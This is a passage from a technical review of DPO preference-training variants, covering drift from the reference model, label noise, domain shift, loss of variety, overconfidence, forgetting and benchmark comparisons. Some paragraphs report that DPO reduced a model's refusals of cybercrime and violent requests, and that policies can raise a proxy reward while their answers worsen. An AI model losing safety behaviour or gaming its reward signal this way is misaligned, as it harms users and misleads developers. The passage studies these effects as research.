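| None | TPMM-DPO | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Iterative DPO | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | TPMM-DPO | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Iterative DPO | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | TPMM-DPO | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Iterative DPO kept improving with clean labels but declined in the third round with noisy labels. On prompts from a different dataset, the decline at 10% noise was larger, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

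TPMM-DPO takes a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, including the SFT model, and uses the merged model as the next reference in place of the latest policy. It learns the weights from preference data, with a term that discourages putting all the weight on one model. At 10% noise, a simple average reached 63.7% in the third round, so keeping earlier models in the reference helped even without learned weights. Learning the weights added nearly five more points.

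Averaging cannot recover information that the labels do not contain. Flipping half the labels removed all information about which response was better, and TPMM-DPO ended with a 50.1% win rate. With 70% flipped, most labels were wrong, and its win rate fell from 49.2% to 46.4% over the three rounds. The experiments measured win rates and rewards but not KL, so they do not show whether the merged reference kept the policy closer to the SFT model or only made its movement less sensitive to noise.

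## What do models lose as they move away from the reference?

A single win rate can hide other losses. As a model drifts, it may give less varied responses, become confident in wrong answers, lose abilities it had before preference training, or improve only on prompts like those in its training data. The preference data can also cause any of these losses, so a loss after DPO doesn't by itself show that drift caused it.

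### Unfamiliar kinds of prompt

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news, those trained on engineering questions were tested on cooking questions, and those trained to refuse cybercrime requests were tested on violent requests. The study compared SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

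These are Llama's win rates against the datasets' own summaries, with GPT-5-nano as judge. All the training data came from Reddit:

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO without SFT | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| DPO after SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
| KTO after SFT | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO after SFT | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
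| PPO after SFT | 44.3% | 59.7% | -15.4 |
| GRPO after SFT | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain. The gap between win rates on Reddit posts and news overstates the problem on its own, because the pretrained model already had a gap of 29 points. After SFT, DPO added about 26 points on Reddit posts and 2 on news, so most of its gains did not transfer, but the news summaries did not get worse. PPO's gap is negative partly because its win rate on Reddit posts fell below that of SFT. The paper labels its DPO runs inconsistently. The main results list the 89.9% run as DPO without SFT, but a later comparison lists the same figures as DPO after SFT.

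The starting model made a large difference. When the SFT data included news summaries as well as Reddit ones, DPO on the same Reddit preferences reached 68.5% on news.

The gaps were close to zero on cooking questions, partly because the judge did not penalise answers for being written in the style of an engineer. With a judge instructed to do so, the score of the DPO model trained on engineering questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

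The clearest loss was in the safety test. SFT on cautious responses from a larger model made OLMo's output safe for 99.8% of cybercrime prompts and 95.6% of violent ones. DPO on pairs in which the larger model's response was preferred then lowered these to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%, as did DPO on Llama. OLMo's drop under DPO resembles the result of the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO moved probability to harmful responses. Karouzos and colleagues did not track probabilities, so they cannot confirm that the cause was the same.

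DPO may have specialised more than KTO only because it moved further from the reference model. Every DPO run used β = 0.1 and a learning rate more than 12 times KTO's, and KL was not reported.

### Variety

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles from the Llama models. They converted each summary into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average similarity between vectors from 1. A higher score means more variety:

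| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on both, preferences from Reddit | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News, with a larger model's summaries as chosen responses | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With Reddit data, DPO nearly halved variety. PPO, which trains on the model's own new responses, reduced it slightly more, so this kind of training does not guarantee variety.

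In the last row, SFT alone had already cut variety to 0.07, so the data, not DPO, caused the collapse. About 10% of these models' summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", almost exactly the larger model's rate, compared with only 0.2% for models trained on Reddit data. Yet DPO on the larger model's summaries won 78.5% of comparisons on news, far more than DPO on Reddit data. The judge saw one summary at a time, so it could not detect that they were all alike.

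Less variety may do little harm in news summaries, which should agree on the facts, but it matters more in creative writing. Models trained with methods that preserve variety may also learn less from the preferences, as the earlier tests of alternative divergences showed.

### Confidence in wrong answers

*The Alignment Paradox* measured calibration and confident errors on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Confident errors are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, where an answer's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. If a model gave every answer with a confidence of 0.9 and half were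 right, its ECE would be 0.4.

The geometric mean of the token probabilities depends on the answer's length. Suppose the first token determines which name the model gives and has a probability of 0.8, while any later tokens are almost certain. A one-token answer then has a confidence of 0.8, but a five-token answer has 0.956 and passes the threshold, although the model is equally unsure of the fact. Comparisons between models that write answers of different lengths therefore need care.

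The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback at three values of β:

| | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| β = 0.1 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

All three measures got worse as β fell. The data stayed the same, so this is reasonable evidence that a looser constraint increases overconfidence. But the effect was small, and at β = 0.2 the model made slightly fewer confident errors than before DPO. An apparent second run at β = 0.1 produced 1,641, which suggests that chance alone does not explain the difference between the highest and lowest values of β.

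Changing the preference data mattered almost as much. At β = 0.1, training on Anthropic's HH dialogues produced 1,718 confident errors, 88 more than training on UltraFeedback. But ECE was lower with HH, at 0.362, so which dataset did more harm depends on the measure. The HH model made more confident errors even though it had a smaller average gap between the scores of its two most likely first tokens. Separating the effects of distance and data would require models trained on different datasets to the same KL.

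Confident errors increased much more across whole training pipelines. In the Tülu 3 family, the pretrained model made 63 confident errors, the SFT model 258, the DPO model 621 and the final model, after reinforcement learning, 852. Each stage changed both the data and the training method, so these figures are even weaker evidence of the effect of drift alone.

### Earlier abilities

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities "forgetting". In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied it in seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, which they trained further on mixtures of general data with legal or medical data. They used 28 existing benchmarks and counted both lost knowledge and changes in behaviour, such as shorter answers or fewer refusals, as forgetting.

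Under matched training conditions, the average score fell by 2.7% after DPO and by 12.7% after SFT. DPO largely preserved factual knowledge, but some other abilities fell by more than the average. In the legal experiments, multilingual performance fell by about 9% in some model families. Refusals of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in the Llama models but only 1.1% in the Qwen models, while Qwen's tool use fell by 5.3%.

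DPO also restored some abilities that SFT had damaged. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below its original level after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after subsequent DPO. Thede and colleagues did not report KL, so it is unclear whether DPO moved these models back towards their original behaviour or further away in a useful direction.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses a DPO variant to update a model's factual knowledge, also found little forgetting. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.071 over the whole process, but the preference stage accounted for only 0.008 of this. Half the data in that stage were general preference pairs, which probably helped preserve earlier abilities, though the researchers did not test their effect separately.

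### Does KL predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that KL from the starting model predicts forgetting when it is measured on prompts from the new task. If so, a developer could estimate the damage without testing every earlier ability.

Their most controlled test used a small network that could recognise digits and clothing. They trained it further to classify digits as odd or even and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and reverse KL explained 93%. The size of the change in weights explained only 34–58%, depending on how they measured it.

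The researchers then constructed the set of correct labels with the lowest possible KL divergence from the original network. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the target distribution directly and kept the training method the same.

The relationship between KL and forgetting was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT at similar performance on the new task, even without a KL penalty, because it kept training on responses the model already tended to give.

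These results apply to DPO only indirectly, because Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it. The closest method they tested was a SimPO-style loss on science questions, with correct responses as chosen and another model's wrong answers as rejected. Training with this loss caused about as much forgetting as SFT and moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did for the same accuracy. But the loss had no reference model, and the paper's formula leaves out the length normalisation that Meng and colleagues found essential to SimPO. Thede and colleagues also measured low forgetting after DPO, which is a further reason not to assume that DPO behaves like this loss.

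In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the KL penalty explains why models forget less under reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with and without the penalty. Removing it made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, since training on responses the model has just generated can keep KL low without a penalty.

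Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct responses from the initial model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch reduced it considerably. They did not test DPO, but their result suggests that refreshing the preference pairs might protect earlier abilities better than raising β.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent relationship when it compared several ways of teaching new facts to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. On one dataset, higher KL came with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following. On another, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore give little support to a general law, though they don't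 refute a link.

### Why equal KL can mean different things

KL measures how much probabilities have changed, regardless of what the responses contain. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly half the time. A policy that always answers correctly has a KL of 0.69, and so does one that always answers wrongly. If the reference begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", a policy that always begins with "Sure" also has a KL of 0.69.

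Averaging the KL over prompts can hide a serious change. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a dangerous act, and the policy's refusal rate on such prompts falls from 99% to 1%. The KL on those prompts is 4.5, but if nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is only 0.0045. The harmless preference for "Sure" would raise the average about 150 times as much if it affected every prompt. The average also depends on which prompts the developer chooses, and a test set without dangerous requests would show no change.

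KL alone therefore does not show whether training has harmed a model. The misspecified policy in the example by Gopalan and colleagues got worse at a KL of only 0.003. In unlearning, by contrast, developers train a model to forget particular information, so it has to move away from the reference on prompts about that information. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the quality of unlearning against KL on such prompts. Quality levelled off as KL grew with a competing method but continued to improve with the paper's own method, so two models at the same KL could differ in how much of that information they had forgotten.

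## Which variants do better in head-to-head tests?

No DPO variant wins consistently. SimPO beats DPO in several comparisons but comes last in another, and in one study ORPO ranks first or last depending on the starting model. A paper that introduces a variant usually compares it with only a few others, under settings that suit the new method, so broader comparisons are more useful. Only one of the five comparisons below measured how far the models moved from their reference models.

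### Ability tests and open-ended answers

In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues compared nine methods by training base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, following Meng and colleagues' set-up for SimPO. The base models went through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large set of AI-generated conversations, and then preference training on UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned models, the team replaced the responses in UltraFeedback with the models' own.

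The table shows average scores on six tests of instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. RRHF is an early method that ranks responses by their average log-probability and adds a next-token loss.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
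| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| CPO | 26.4 | 32.9 | 33.1 | 38.6 |
| R-DPO | 26.0 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |

In Liu and colleagues' results, ORPO has the highest average on the Mistral base model, but on Llama SLiC-HF leads and ORPO is fourth. The paper nevertheless says that ORPO consistently has the highest average on both base models. ORPO's lead on Mistral comes almost entirely from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. ORPO scored 28.4 on it, and KTO, the runner-up overall, scored 12.9. On the other five tests, ORPO averaged 32.2 and KTO 31.8.

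No method clearly improved the instruction-tuned models. Every method lowered Mistral-Instruct's average, ORPO most of all. On Llama-3-Instruct, only RRHF finished above the starting model, by 0.1 points. These models had already been trained extensively, so another round had less room to improve them and was more likely to make them worse. Liu and colleagues report a single score for each combination of model and method, without repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

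Preference data mostly reward answers that a judge likes, which these six tests measure only indirectly. Yuan and colleagues, who developed Hybrid-DPO, used the same four starting models and a very similar set-up to test open-ended answers on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. Their comparison adds FocalPO, which gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and RainbowPO, which combines several earlier changes, including length normalisation.

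Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the raw win rate on Arena-Hard, both in per cent:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 / 7.9 | 24.3 / 23.0 | 35.1 / 15.4 | 40.9 / 31.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 11.6 / 5.4 | 19.8 / 14.3 | 32.4 / 16.9 | 36.7 / 25.1 |
| CPO | 13.1 / 6.4 | 22.3 / 12.2 | 34.9 / 21.0 | 38.1 / 30.0 |
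| KTO | 12.9 / 6.6 | 23.6 / 18.4 | 35.0 / 17.5 | 40.5 / 30.5 |
| SimPO | 27.3 / 11.2 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 46.0 / 32.1 |
| FocalPO | 25.8 / 8.2 | 27.2 / 27.9 | 35.9 / 18.7 | 45.1 / 30.2 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 / 9.5 | 31.8 / 31.0 | 36.5 / 18.2 | 46.7 / 32.5 |
| RainbowPO | 28.4 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 28.6 | 35.7 / 18.2 | 46.7 / 31.3 |
| Hybrid-DPO | 32.8 / 13.9 | 34.7 / 33.5 | 38.9 / 25.2 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

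SLiC-HF had the lowest length-controlled win rate with all four starting models, although it had the best average on the ability tests with Llama-3-Base. KTO did better than DPO on the ability tests with both base models but worse on AlpacaEval 2. The two teams trained their models separately, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the choice of test can reverse a ranking.

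Hybrid-DPO's first place depends on its SimPO-trained reference model and added margin. Without them, it scores 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-Base, higher than DPO but lower than SimPO, RainbowPO and TR-DPO.

Correcting for answer length also changes the ranking. With Mistral-Instruct, Hybrid-DPO leads SimPO by 7.9 points on the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate but by only 0.5 after the correction. CPO leads DPO by 8.5 points on the raw rate but trails it by 0.2 on the corrected one. CPO's second place on Arena-Hard for the same model may therefore be partly due to long answers, since that score has no length correction. With the larger Mistral-Nemo-12B, SimPO beats DPO by 1.7 points on the length-controlled win rate but loses by 2.8 on the raw rate and by 1.6 on Arena-Hard.

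Yuan and colleagues also ran six ability tests and concluded that Hybrid-DPO causes no extra loss of general ability. The average scores support this, but Llama-3-Instruct's mathematics score fell most after Hybrid-DPO. The model solved 74.8% of GSM8K problems before preference training, 73.5% after DPO, 71.3% after SimPO and 70.3% after Hybrid-DPO. Higher scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, offset much of this loss in the average.

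### Tuning can matter more than the loss

The same loss can give very different results in different studies. Mistral-Base trained with DPO scored 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2 in experiments by Meng and colleagues, and 22.6% in those by Yuan and colleagues. This 7.5-point gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in either study, which was 6.4 points in the first and 4.7 in the second.

Yuan and colleagues tried two learning rates and two values of β for each method they trained, and kept the combination with the lowest validation loss. As Kruzhilov showed, losses at different values of β aren't comparable, so this rule may have picked a poor β for some methods.

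Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who had earlier developed TR-DPO, searched much more widely in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models with eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each and usually three or four learning rates. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they also push each response's score up or down separately. Two of the pointwise losses, NCA and ASFT, are new to this report.

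The team first had to make ORPO comparable with the rest. They gave it a separate SFT stage, removed the next-token loss and added a β. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, with UltraFeedback as the data for both stages:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO as published, from the base model | 14.8% |
| ORPO after SFT, with its next-token loss | 13.4% |
| ORPO after SFT, without its next-token loss | 24.1% |
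| DPO after SFT | 23.4% |

Adding an SFT stage helped ORPO only after the next-token loss was removed. The good results for ORPO in the rest of the study therefore come from a modified method without this loss, which ties the published version to the chosen responses.

Tuning β improved ASFT even more, raising its win rate on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model by 43 points, to 87.2%. The other seven losses all scored between 90% and 93% at their best settings, because the task was too easy to show which was better.

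The losses did separate on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard win rate | Best β | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5% | 1 | 0.0000006 |
| ORPO, modified | pairwise | 20.9% | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0% | 0.003 | 0.000001 |
| APO-zero | pointwise | 17.3% | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
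| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5% | 0.1 | 0.0000007 |

Each win rate has a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so the order among the four pairwise losses is uncertain. The split between the two groups is clearer, because every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, both here and on AlpacaEval 2, and the same happened with Mistral-7B. If the eight methods were ranked at random, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. However, the groups overlapped with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same data.

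This result raises doubts about Cal-DPO and APO-zero, which aim to prevent likelihood displacement. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that correcting shared shifts in the two responses' scores uses up some of the model's capacity. The model has capacity to spare on an easy task, and neither kind of loss achieves much on a very hard one, so the difference appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their evidence comes from small controlled experiments and statistics on the real data. They leave open whether correcting a shared shift is useful.

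The finite targets in IPO and Cal-DPO also did little to constrain the model at the values of β that gave the best answers, contrary to their designers' intent. At β = 0.001, IPO's target margin is 500. A pair is unlikely to reach that in one epoch, so the squared loss keeps pushing the margin up throughout training. At β = 0.0003, Cal-DPO's target is a log-ratio of about 1,670 on the chosen response. A log-ratio can never exceed the size of the reference's log-probability, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the reference gives a response a log-probability of -400, the log-ratio cannot exceed 400, and the target is impossible to reach.

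The amount of SFT also changed the ranking. All eight methods reached at least 95% of their full score when SFT used about 10% of UltraChat (some 21,000 conversations). When SFT used only 1–5%, DPO and IPO did better than the others, which may mean that a reference model helps most when the starting model is poorly prepared.

### Different tasks and judges

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times. They tried three learning rates, three weights for a KL penalty and three values of a method-specific setting. Their DPO trains online, on newly collected preferences, so the results provide little evidence about offline DPO.

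The table gives win rates against the SFT model on 200 prompts, according to reward models of two sizes. GRPO and PPO are the reinforcement learning methods described earlier.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | HH dialogues, 2B judge | HH dialogues, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| KTO | 52% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
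| SLiC | 48% | 48% | 49% | 52% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best methods. It did well on summaries, but on the dialogues it was no better than the SFT model. On summaries, IPO scored higher than DPO with the smaller judge, but the two scored equally with the larger one. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the researchers estimate that their judge is only 70% accurate, so the small differences are unreliable.

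The way Spangher and colleagues chose the best runs could also favour over-optimised models. Their first filter combined the training reward with overlap between the model's text and human-written text. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can raise a proxy reward while its answers get worse. Spangher and colleagues found that some of the high-reward runs had collapsed into repeating the same output.

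They also conclude that a weak KL penalty tends to work best. DPO was an exception. On both tasks where a learned reward model supplied the training signal, its best KL weight was 0.3, the highest value they tried.

### Are the losses equivalent?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reaches the strongest negative conclusion. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems for 11 of the 20 losses:

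| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
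| APO | 48.1% | 2.7 | -1.7 | 0.32 |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | -4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | -11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size, and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

The experiment cannot support a conclusion that strong. Nineteen comparisons at the usual 5% level would probably produce a false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes real improvements hard to detect. If two losses each have a standard deviation of 2 points over five seeds, their means must differ by about 5.5 points to meet the stricter threshold. ORPO's advantage of 4.1 points did not meet it, although an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that advantage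 runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points.

Li states in the appendix that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point. That cannot be right if the test failed to detect a difference of 4.1 points. Showing that two losses are equivalent requires ruling out differences large enough to matter, and these intervals are too wide for that.

The seeds are also a problem, because Li discovered that a software fault had fed the data to the model in the same order whatever the seed. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Li nevertheless reports a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every loss and does not explain what caused the variation in those 12, so the p-values are hard to interpret.

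After correcting the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and IPO 52.2%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. Three seeds are few, but the results suggest that the two losses differ. SFT on the correct solutions did better than both, at 54.4%.

The order of the losses may not be random. The six that did best add a next-token loss, protect the chosen response or set a finite target. However, a pattern found after the fact is weak evidence, and APO, which also acts on each response separately, came below DPO.

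SimPO's poor result probably has more to do with its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the two responses' average log-probabilities had to differ by 5 to reach the margin, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example with β = 2 and γ = 1. The table shows each pair's weight in the gradient under the two settings:

| Difference in average log-probability | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
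| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

Under Li's settings, the weight hardly falls as the model learns, so almost nothing slows the drift. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen2.5 models, the best β was 20, which is 200 times Li's value. Li also used a learning rate of 0.000001, the one at which SimPO over-optimised in Çağatan and Akgün's tests.

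### SimPO's lead at 7 billion parameters

SimPO went from worst to best when Li switched to a 7-billion-parameter model and LoRA training, with β and γ unchanged. But the ranking depends on whether the software accepts an answer only in the required format (strict matching) or looks for a number anywhere in the response (flexible matching).

| Method | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
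| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under flexible matching, DPO leads and SimPO falls to fourth. Li acknowledges that formatting causes the reversal, but still recommends SimPO for models of this size. SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points under strict matching, and repeated runs at this size gave identical scores, so they don't show how much scores vary by chance.

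At 3 billion parameters, whether training helped depends on the matching rule. SFT raised strict accuracy from 10.7% to 18.0% and DPO raised it to 16.5%, but flexible accuracy fell from 62.9% to 44.3% with SFT and 42.9% with DPO. The models became better at following the format but, by the looser measure, worse at getting the right number.

The differences between methods on GSM8K mostly vanished on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Six methods differed by an average of 0.47 points across three tests of general reasoning. This suggests that most of the variation on GSM8K came from behaviour specific to that task.

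### Only one study measured KL

Of the five teams, only Gorbatovski and colleagues reported KL divergence from the reference model for the losses they compared. For each loss and each β, they kept the learning rate with the best win rate and plotted that win rate against KL divergence. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the plot doesn't show that any loss reliably gives better answers for the same amount of drift.

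At large values of β, most models stayed close to the reference model, with a KL divergence near zero. ORPO and ASFT did not, because their losses don't include a reference model.

The team measured KL with the same sampling settings it used to generate answers. Those settings allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so these KL estimates could miss drift towards rarer tokens.

In the other four studies, a higher win rate could come from a better loss function or simply from moving further from the reference model. Spangher and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty but did not report the resulting KL divergence.

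### Settings in published recipes

Developers of open models have mostly stayed close to the original DPO loss, but their settings vary:

| Recipe | Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | DPO | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 3 |
| Zephyr settings, as used by Yuan and colleagues | DPO | 0.01 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | length-normalised DPO | 5 | 0.0000005 | 1 |

Tülu 3's β is numerically much larger than the others, but it multiplies the average log-ratio per token. With β = 5, this is equivalent to multiplying the total log-ratio by 0.01 for a 500-token response and by 0.005 for a 1,000-token response. These multipliers are close to the β values of 0.003 to 0.01 that Gorbatovski and colleagues found worked best for DPO on UltraFeedback. They found that 0.05 or 0.1 worked best on mathematics, so a recipe for general chat may not suit a narrower task.

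Olmo 3 also uses length-normalised DPO. Its developers changed the data more than the loss, pairing a strong model's responses with those of a much weaker one, following the delta learning hypothesis. SmolLM 3 uses APO, one of the pointwise losses that did worse than DPO in the larger comparisons.
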